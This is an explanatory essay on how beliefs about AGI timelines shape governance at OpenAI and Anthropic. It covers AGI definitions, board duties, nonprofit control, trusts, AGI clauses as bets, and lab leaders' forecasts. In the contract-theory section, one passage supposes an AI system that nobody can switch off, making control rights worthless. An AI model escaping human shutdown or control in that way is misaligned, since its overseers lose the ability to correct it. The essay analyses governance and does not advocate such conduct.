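# How beliefs about AGI timelines shape corporate governance at AI labs

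## AGI timelines and who controls a company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. Several companies are trying to build it, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have unusual rules about who is in charge if they succeed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and now runs its business through a company that the charity controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by a group that left OpenAI (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint four of its seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The company joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS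 News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

People at both companies had opinions about how soon AGI would come, and the companies' charters, share terms and contracts partly reflect those opinions. How far the opinions caused these arrangements is harder to establish. It helps to know first exactly what these people were forecasting and what a board of directors can do about it.

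### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than the AI labs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces it to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Gubrud was writing about international security, according to a comparison of definitions by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Shane Legg coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book.

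Definitions of AGI have since differed in what they measure. OpenAI uses economic output, defining AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered the Charter, a statement of OpenAI's principles, in April 2018. Testing whether a system meets this definition would require estimating how much of the work people do, weighted by its economic value, the system does better with little supervision.

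*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI differently, as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests psychologists use on people and covers ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially weak results in long-term memory storage. OpenAI has since replaced both models. Neither score measures how much paid work either model could have done.

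Burnell and colleagues count ten faculties and propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile would do at least as well as nearly everyone. A company could reasonably call either system AGI, though the two might arrive years apart. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, from 2023, has five levels of AGI, so anyone who uses it to predict when AGI will arrive must say which level they mean.

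Small changes in wording can also change which systems count as AGI. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. The Charter's definition is not limited to cognitive tasks, and it requires the system to outperform humans rather than match them. A model that equalled accountants and programmers but could not do physical work such as plumbing might therefore meet Fortune's definition but not the Charter's.

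*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of AGI and observes that many of the proposed definitions come from AI companies and are influenced by their own products. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some commercial models may already amount to a kind of AGI, citing Claude's skill at programming. Under that definition, AGI would already exist, so there would be no arrival date to forecast.

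### What a timeline is

An AGI timeline is a person's or organisation's estimate of when AGI will arrive. People often give one year, which hides most of what they believe. A set of probabilities by date is better. Here is an invented example, from someone in December 2026 who uses the Charter's definition:

| AGI by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% |
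| 2045 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. This person's median is the end of 2035, meaning they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. They give a 15% chance that it comes in 2029 or 2030. A colleague could have the same median but give only a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The two would name the same year if asked when AGI will arrive, but they might disagree about whether the company needs emergency rules by next summer.

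A forecast like this also changes as time passes without AGI. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Our forecaster removes the first 25% and rescales the remaining 75%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 becomes 25 out of 75, or one in three. If the probability between 2035 and 2045 is spread evenly across those years, the median moves to about 2040, but a date in a contract signed in 2026 stays the same.

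### Boards and what directors owe

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The board picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Stockholders have no general right to run the business. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Meetings and Voting for Directors* explains that their main power is to vote for directors and on certain large transactions. Those who dislike the company's direction can back a different board or sell their shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason. Whoever can choose and remove the directors therefore controls the company, even without running it directly.

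Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary corporation, they must act for the benefit of the stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that Delaware's Court of Chancery restated this rule in July 2026. Directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for stockholders, and may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When directors sell control of the company, they must seek the best price reasonably available.

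Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Directors therefore have an incentive to put stockholders first, even where the law lets them consider other interests. Founders who want something else have to change the company's governance structure, which lawyers can do in several ways.

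One way to structure a company is nonprofit control, in which a charity chooses the directors of a business. A charity has no owners. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, quoted in JD Supra's *Nonprofits and Prohibited Inurement*, exempts it from federal income tax on condition that none of its net earnings go to insiders. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a full version of nonprofit control, in which the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time.

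The charity has no stockholders to hold its directors accountable. State attorneys general oversee charities, and those of California and Delaware could each have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out. Private individuals are a weaker check. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit structure and lost because he had waited too long. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says the case shows how hard it is to rely on individuals to enforce a charity's obligations.

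A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors are elected as in an ordinary corporation but have different duties. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. Directors of MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. In the July 2026 ruling, the court held that the duty to get the best price does not bind a PBC's directors, and it dismissed the case.

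This freedom protects directors who balance interests carelessly nearly as well as those who do it carefully. A PBC director meets the legal standard if the decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Stockholders can, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, so stockholders would need about $17 billion of stock to sue. If the company were listed, they would need only $2 million.

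A company's certificate of incorporation can give a special class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. This lets a shareholder have voting power out of proportion to its financial stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects to such an arrangement, in which the OpenAI Foundation has a Class N share that would let it keep controlling the board after selling its entire 26% stake.

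A trust can hold the special shares instead of a charity or an investor. Most trusts exist for named people, but a Delaware statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also allows purpose trusts, which need no identifiable beneficiary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust whose trustees hold shares that have very little financial value but carry the power to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the Trust as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees appoint their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. The company can sue to enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

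### How a date gets into a document

None of these devices depends on when AGI arrives, but founders and investors can attach terms to them that reflect a forecast. There are five main ways to do this.

- A right can begin or end on a fixed date. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, would keep rights to its models and products through 2032.
- A probability can set off a duty. OpenAI made a stop-and-assist commitment in its Charter, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
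- An event can be the trigger, whenever it happens. Under the October 2025 terms Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods once an expert panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.
- A ceiling can presuppose a horizon, since its effect depends on how large profits grow and how soon. OpenAI (2019) set a profit cap for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment.
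- A power can take effect after a delay. Anthropic gave the Trust a phase-in, under which it would elect a majority of the board within four years.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an AGI clause, which tied commercial rights to AGI's arrival. The companies announced a new deal in April 2026, and Willison (2026) read its wording as the end of that clause.

### Did the forecast cause the structure?

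A date in a document is only weak evidence that the date came from a forecast. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it gave no date for AGI. It said it needed billions of dollars for computing and wanted to offer staff something like startup equity. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* relays a further explanation from Wired, that OpenAI was trying to compete with corporate groups such as Google DeepMind.

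Tax rules could also explain an unusual corporate structure. The tax exemption is a reason to start as a charity, and the ban on paying a charity's earnings to insiders is a reason to add a company later. Another possible motive is personal control. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that he had sued because he could not have sole control of the organisation. That is one litigant's claim about another, but a wish to be in charge could influence anyone's choice of corporate structure. Founders could set up an unusual company for any of these reasons, even if they had no view on when AGI would come.

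Rival explanations, such as the need for capital, partly depend on timelines. A company that expects AGI in five years needs billions now, while one that expects it in fifty can wait for computing to get cheaper. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". So even if a company chose its structure to raise capital, its timelines may explain why it needed the capital so urgently.

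A second and easier mistake is to confuse the belief that AGI will come soon with the belief that it will be very powerful. Someone who thinks it will transform the world may want a charity in control whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe AI "may soon become immensely powerful", which combines the two beliefs. A useful test is to ask whether the founders would have written the same governance term if they had expected equally powerful AGI to arrive forty years later. A general promise to benefit humanity would probably be unchanged, but a promise about the next two years would serve very little purpose.

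The best evidence that AGI timelines shaped a company's structure would be a private message, written before the structure existed, in which someone with the power to choose it predicts when AGI will arrive and uses that date to argue for a particular term. Public statements are weaker evidence. In *Built to benefit everyone*, published the day OpenAI's restructuring closed, board chair Taylor (2025) said that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That may have been the reason for the restructuring, but it is also what a chair might say to the public after nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general.

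Terms are stronger evidence that beliefs about AGI timelines shaped a company's governance when they have no ordinary commercial use or leave their drafters with less money or power. A definition of AGI in a contract has no ordinary commercial use, because startups routinely raise money and hire people without one. If forecasts drove the terms, the terms should change when forecasts change, in the direction the new forecast implies. Companies with similar needs for capital but different timelines should also have different terms. If a company loosened its limits whenever it needed money, while its leaders' timelines stayed the same, the need for money is the better explanation.

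No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding structure. The jury in Musk's case heard three weeks of testimony but decided only that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### Main events, 2015 to November 2026

Most of the open conflict happened in the last three years. It includes the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a long fight over the nonprofit's control, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* covers from September 2024 onward. Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that both companies had filed to go public by June 2026.

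| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board | OpenAI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | The Next Web |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control | OpenAI |
| 2019 | Microsoft begins funding OpenAI | Fortune |
| 2021 | Anthropic writes an early version of the Trust into its investment documents | Anthropic |
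| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the Trust's design | Anthropic |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns four days later | Stokel-Walker |
| September 2024 | News breaks of a plan to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI | Transformer |
| May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control | Obsolete |
| 28 October 2025 | 2025 recapitalisation: OpenAI's business becomes a PBC under the OpenAI Foundation, and the profit caps end | OpenAI |
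| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft make revenue payments independent of technical progress | Willison |
| 18 May 2026 | Musk loses his case against OpenAI | Goldman |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI file confidentially to go public | Grinstein |
| 29 July 2026 | A Delaware court rules on the duties of PBC directors in a sale of control | Greco and Guarnera |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first trustees, joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | Stokel-Walker |
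| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | CBS News |

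## What contract theory predicts when the parties disagree about dates

Long before AI labs existed, economists and lawyers studied deals between people with different forecasts, mostly in venture capital and company takeovers. Their work suggests which terms such people should agree on and when they should want to change them. These predictions can be checked against the AI companies' documents.

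### Why a charity cannot pay out its profits

In 1980, Henry Hansmann proposed the leading economic explanation of nonprofit businesses. Hwang and Lund summarise it in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) as contract failure, meaning that some buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. A family choosing a nursing home cannot watch the staff all day, so an owner could cut back on care and keep the savings. A charity is barred from paying its profits to insiders, so its managers have less to gain from such cuts and the family has some reason to trust them.

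A lab that promises to build AGI for everyone's benefit offers something even harder to inspect than nursing care. Donors cannot see whether its researchers are careful, and most of humanity has no dealings with the lab. Hansmann's theory therefore gives the founders a reason to set the lab up as a charity, whatever their timelines.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the theory, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits control Carlsberg and IKEA, whose customers can judge beer and furniture for themselves. They argue that a shared purpose can partly replace supervision by shareholders, because it aligns employees' goals with the organisation's. If they are right, a nonprofit lab depends heavily on its employees' motives, which may change once the employees own valuable shares.

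### Control that depends on what happens

Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so economists call them incomplete. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a computer maker and a software company signing a deal in 1980, when they could not have written a clause about the internet. The parties can still agree in advance on who will decide when something unexpected happens, and *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) examines who that should be.

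In one contract theory model, an entrepreneur has an idea but no money, and an investor has money and cares only about cash. The entrepreneur also gets private benefits from the project, such as satisfaction or reputation. If the project produces cash V and private benefits B, and the entrepreneur receives a fraction θ of the cash, the entrepreneur will try to maximise B + θV and the investor will try to maximise V. Their combined payoff is B + V, which neither of them is trying to maximise.

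Hart illustrates this with an entrepreneur who receives 10% of the cash and would lose $100 of private benefit if the project stopped. If stopping would save $200, it would be better for the entrepreneur and the investor jointly, but the project would continue under the entrepreneur, who would gain only $20 by stopping and lose $100. If stopping would save only $80, continuing would be better for them jointly, but an investor in charge would stop, because the $100 loss falls on the entrepreneur.

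Aghion and Bolton let control depend on events. The investor takes control when pursuing cash would do little damage, and the entrepreneur takes control when it would do a lot. The parties set the dividing line so that the investor expects to recover the investment. A later comment on the paper, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result holds only under an additional condition.

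Real contracts look broadly like this. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors often gained control if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and gave up most of it if the company did very well. *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) extends Aghion and Bolton's model to reproduce this gradual shift.

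The same reasoning can explain an AGI clause. If we treat the founders' mission as a private benefit, pursuing profit might damage that mission most when AGI arrives, so the founders or their charity should be in control then. However, the model counts only the two parties' gains, so it doesn't show that founders in control would do what is best for everyone else.

The investor must also break even. An investor who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive during the contract needs little in return for giving up control and profits after AGI, while one who expects most of the profits to come after AGI needs a lot. The size of the investment also matters. Hart reports that venture capitalists have less control in late funding rounds, when the company needs less cash relative to its prospects. AI labs have needed more cash as they have grown, so the model predicts that investors will gain control over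 time even if nobody's forecast changes.

The parties don't disagree about the future in the published model, but they did in the original. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that he and Aghion first assumed an entrepreneur who was more optimistic than the investor. The entrepreneur kept control where their opinions differed most and gave it up where they differed least. Colleagues almost unanimously advised them to drop the differences of opinion, so they used private benefits instead. The discarded version fits AI labs rather well, since AGI is the event founders and investors are most likely to disagree about.

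### An AGI clause as a bet

Two people who disagree about the future can sometimes make a deal because they disagree. They can use a contingent contract, whose terms depend on a later event. For example, Harvard's Program on Negotiation suggests asking a contractor to accept a large discount if the work is late. A contractor who honestly expects to finish on time should be willing to agree.

Buyers and sellers of companies use a similar device called an earnout, in which the seller receives more money later if the business does well. Gilson's *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* (1984) treats earnouts as a response to differing expectations. Eliaz and Spiegler's *Speculative Contracts* (2005) proposes viewing contingent contracts in general as bets between people with different prior beliefs, whereas the usual explanation is that they give someone a reason to work hard.

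Suppose an investor has rights to a lab's technology that both sides agree would be worth $100 billion after AGI. The lab wants a clause that ends those rights if AGI arrives during the contract. The investor thinks there is a 5% chance of that, so it puts the clause's expected cost at $5 billion. The lab thinks the chance is 30%, so it values the clause at $30 billion. If the lab pays any price between the two, both sides are better off by their own estimates.

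Suppose they settle on $12 billion, which the lab pays by giving the investor a larger stake. The investor thinks it has gained $7 billion, and the lab thinks it has gained $18 billion. These expected gains total $25 billion, but the clause creates no wealth. If AGI arrives, $100 billion in rights passes from the investor to the lab. If it does not, the lab gets nothing for its $12 billion.

Now let the forecasts change:

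| Investor's estimate | Lab's estimate | Cost to investor | Value to lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | $5 billion | $30 billion | Both gain by signing |
| 30% | 30% | $30 billion | $30 billion | Neither gains by signing or cancelling |
| 30% | 10% | $30 billion | $10 billion | Both gain by cancelling |

Once the investor's estimate reaches 30%, it has accepted $12 billion for a clause that it now thinks costs it $30 billion, so it will look for a way out. But the lab still values the clause at $30 billion and has no reason to sell it for less. A change in the investor's forecast therefore creates pressure to renegotiate, but not a price that suits both sides.

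Something else has to change as well. The lab might become less optimistic, as in the last row. Or it might urgently need money or computing power, and the investor could refuse to provide them unless the clause is removed. An observer could then easily mistake the shortage for a change of mind about AGI. Renegotiation is common in ordinary finance too. Bolton cites a study by Roberts and Sufi, which found that companies and their lenders renegotiate over 90% of long-term corporate debt before it falls due.

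The lab may know more than the investor because it sees its own models first. An investor who realises this should wonder why the lab is so keen on the clause, and perhaps raise its own estimate. That would narrow the disagreement and could end the bet before anyone signs. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) tests for such hidden information in takeovers. If sellers used earnouts to show that their companies were better than they looked, the estimated value of the earnouts should rise after the sale, as buyers confirmed this. It did not change significantly, which suggests that earnouts deal mainly with uncertainty rather than hidden information. Takeovers are only a rough guide, because buyers can usually inspect a company's past earnings, and no lab yet has any from AGI.

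### When a trigger fails

The example assumes that everyone will know when AGI has arrived. The venture capital contracts in Kaplan and Strömberg's study rely on events that outsiders can check, such as a patent grant or the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of a drug. The agencies that make these decisions have no stake in the contract. No agency certifies AGI, and competing definitions would make it hard to set one up.

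If the lab alone can declare AGI, it can take $100 billion in rights from the investor by doing so, which gives it a reason to declare early. If the investor has to agree, it has an equally good reason never to do so. Takeover lawyers know this problem. Jenkins (2019) relays a warning that once a sale closes, each side has a financial incentive to read any ambiguous milestone in its own favour. A lab that stood to lose from AGI could instead delay a model or avoid testing it thoroughly. Hart notes that an entrepreneur who would lose control after a success might similarly manipulate the accounts to hide it.

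Economists distinguish between what the parties can observe and what they can prove to a court. The lab and the investor might both believe that an AI model is AGI, but neither could prove it to a judge. Their contract could instead use a cruder measure that a judge can check. In Yerramilli's economic model, for example, control depends on a performance measure that only partly matches the company's true condition. For AGI, the measure could be a test score or an amount of profit.

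The disagreement about dates matters again if the contract relies on a crude test for AGI. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a test detects AGI 90% of the time when it has arrived and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it has not. The investor, starting from a 5% probability of AGI, expects a true alarm with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% and a false one with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so it thinks only about a third of alarms would be genuine. The lab starts from 30%, so by the same calculation it thinks nearly 80% would be genuine. The lab might reasonably call this a good test while the investor refuses to sign any contract that relies on it.

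This problem has partial remedies. Bolton cites a 1999 theoretical result by Maskin and Tirole that carefully designed rules for getting the parties to report what they know can make an observable fact provable. A simpler remedy is to ask outside experts, as OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to do in October 2025, though someone still has to choose the experts and tell them which definition to use. A fixed date avoids the problem, but it may be many years too early or too late.

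Timing causes trouble even when the trigger is clear. When the investor signs, a 5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion. On the day AGI arrives, the investor faces the full loss and could rationally spend billions on lawyers or on hiring away the lab's staff. Battauz, Gatti and colleagues (2016) observe in *Earnouts* that existing ways of valuing earnouts ignored the risk that the buyer defaults before paying and the risk that the parties end up in court. An AGI clause would probably carry more legal risk than an ordinary earnout because its trigger is vaguer.

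Control may also be worthless by the time it is transferred. The law professor Roberto Tallarita made this objection in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell (2024). Aghion and Bolton's approach gives someone the right to decide what happens to an asset when the contract doesn't cover the situation, but that right is useless if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. Tallarita concludes that governments will have to impose controls like those on nuclear weapons and biohazards.

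### The case for promising early

If AGI makes people less willing to share its profits, they could promise beforehand to share them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits so large that they could hardly earn them without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The report measures these profits as a share of world economic output.

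Promising to share a windfall costs a company less in expectation if it signs early, while the windfall still seems unlikely. Suppose a hypothetical company promises to give away a fifth of a possible $1 trillion windfall. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of earning the windfall, the promise costs $2 billion in expectation. If it waits until the chance is 50%, the same promise costs $100 billion. Companies may also find it easier to agree while none of them knows who will win.

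The profit trigger is better than a declaration of AGI because profits appear in audited accounts. A company could still try to keep its reported profits down, for instance by spending more on computing.

Enforcement is a harder problem. The promise was easy to make because it applies only if the company becomes enormously rich, but that is also when breaking it becomes more tempting. Someone has to be able to enforce it then, and the people who benefit may be strangers with no right to sue. Competition for capital is another problem. In Gatti's account, Tallarita expects a company that firmly rules out profits to attract less capital than rivals that leave the question open. A windfall clause partly avoids this objection, because it leaves ordinary profits alone and will hardly matter to investors who doubt the windfall will happen. It would start to deter investors once they came to expect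 the windfall.

Early promises are ambiguous evidence of what people believed about AGI. A founder who expects AGI soon may promise to share the profits out of conviction, while an investor may accept the same promise because AGI seems so unlikely.

### Amoral drift

A company might also abandon its promises gradually, without any change in its forecasts. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift. They imagine a listed company with good intentions and a bidder who could make more money by behaving worse. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and accepts the bidder's higher price. The board expects this, so it drops its good intentions first to keep control.

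The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private companies without scattered shareholders. The chapter sees the main threat in "superstakeholders", mainly employees and the big technology companies that provide computing, who hold valuable equity and also supply something the company cannot do without. OpenAI and Anthropic had limited their shareholders' power, but employees could still threaten to leave and a supplier could threaten to cut off computing. Tallarita similarly argues that an investor with no votes can hire staff away and use their skills without the old restrictions.

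The chapter considers paying employees partly according to how safely the company behaves. It raises the difficulty that companies typically award such pay after three years, which would not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous decades later. Delaying the pay for decades would make hiring hard. But if AGI is two years away, the harm might appear before employees receive the pay. People with short timelines should therefore find safety-linked pay more promising than the chapter suggests, provided that someone trustworthy can measure safety.

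Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that a company's appointed guardians may also do too much, whereas most critics expect them to do too little. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

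Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a second failure of this kind. They recommend a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, and they note that Anthropic has one. This would make guardians more cautious, but it could also bring back the investor pressure they are meant to resist. The evidence is thin, since Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with such guardians, and one of those is an ice cream company rather than an AI lab.

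Disagreement about dates makes both dangers worse. A director who thinks AGI may arrive next year cannot wait for much evidence before acting. An investor who expects it in twenty years will consider the same decision reckless.

### Predictions to test

Together these theories suggest what to look for in the documents and conflicts:

- AGI clauses should appear where a lab expects AGI sooner than its investor does, and the lab should give up something valuable to get them.
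- Investors should try to remove or weaken these clauses after their own estimates rise, and should succeed mainly when the lab needs money or has become less optimistic itself.
- As AGI seems to get closer, the parties should replace triggers that one side can declare with dates, sums of money or outside judges.
- Companies should weaken their promises to share enormous profits as those profits become more likely, unless an outsider can enforce the promises. If amoral drift is responsible, they should go on loosening the limits even when forecasters push AGI further into the future.
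- When directors clash with a chief executive, the side with the support of the employees and computing suppliers should usually win, even if the other side has the votes.

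## Public forecasts and surveys of when AGI will arrive

In theory, an AGI clause makes most sense when a lab expects AGI sooner than its investors do. Checking this against real companies requires knowing who expected what, and when. Lab leaders have often talked in public about when AGI will arrive, and other researchers have given their estimates in several surveys. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 or later, but OpenAI had its charity and its profit cap by 2019, and Anthropic had drafted its Trust by 2021. The evidence is therefore more useful for explaining why the companies later changed their structures than why they first chose them.

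### What lab leaders predicted

In December 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less", as Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'*. When rumours spread two weeks after that that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman denied them and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x", Fortune (2025) reported.

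His later statements were bolder. That September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if extraordinarily capable models had not arrived by 2030, Fortune reported. In February 2026 he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). By December he was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.

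The table lists these statements alongside forecasts by Musk and three other leaders. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

| Date | Who | When | What would arrive | Where they said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sutskever, with co-founder Greg Brockman | Hard to predict | Human-level AI | OpenAI's founding announcement |
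| July 2020 | Musk | Within five years | AI vastly smarter than humans | Interview with The New York Times |
| July 2023 | Sutskever, with Jan Leike | Possibly by the end of the decade | Superintelligence | OpenAI blog post |
| April 2024 | Musk | Probably 2025, or within two years | AI smarter than the smartest human | Interview with fund manager Nicolai Tangen |
| October 2024 | Amodei | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* |
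| December 2024 | Altman | Sooner than most people think | AGI, undefined | Heath |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | In five to ten years | AI with all the complex abilities people have | Press briefing in London |
| September 2025 | Altman | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | Die Welt, via Fortune |
| November 2025 | Sutskever | In 5 to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
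| January 2026 | Amodei | In a few years at most, if the trend continues | AI better than humans at essentially everything | Essay |
| February 2026 | Altman | "Pretty close" | AGI, undefined | Tech Newsday |
| December 2026 | Altman | On the eve of it | The singularity | a16z podcast, via Sanders |

Almost every row describes a different event. Altman's 2025 forecast would come true if a model made a scientific discovery that people had been unable to make, even if the model could not do most paid work, as the Charter's definition requires. Sutskever may not have changed his mind between 2023 and 2025, although his later forecast seems more cautious. In 2023 he said what was possible by 2030, and in 2025 he gave a range beginning in 2030.

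None of these forecasts comes with a probability, so it is hard to say whether most of them were right. Musk's first forecast is easier to judge. Its five years ended in July 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released the next month, scored only 57% on the test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult. By then Musk had already made his second forecast, with a deadline of about April 2026.

### Why a leader's forecast is weak evidence

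A leader who says AGI is near also gives investors a reason to invest now and researchers a reason to join. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". But the incentive doesn't always favour early dates. Altman's denial in January 2025 lowered expectations that OpenAI would have struggled to meet.

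Leaders can also retract a forecast without penalty. Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In the same profile, quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". An investor who had relied on the first remark would have had no legal or contractual claim.

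A lab leader's forecast partly reflects the lab's own plans. Altman helps decide how much OpenAI spends on computing, so his forecasts for 2030 partly describe what the company intends to build. His role makes him better informed than most forecasters, but it also gives him a reason to sound confident.

A board decides by vote, and even a sincere forecast is only one person's view. We cannot infer from Amodei's dates what Anthropic's other directors expect, still less what its trustees expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that even when two people accept the same forecast, they may reach different decisions because they weigh the harms and benefits differently. One director who expects AGI in three years might want to slow down, while another might want to raise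 money quickly so that a less careful rival does not get there first.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of these problems, since most respondents have no company to promote. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, many of them AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

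The research group AI Impacts ran the largest surveys, asking nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence, where machines outperform people at every task, and full automation of labour, where they could outperform people in every occupation.

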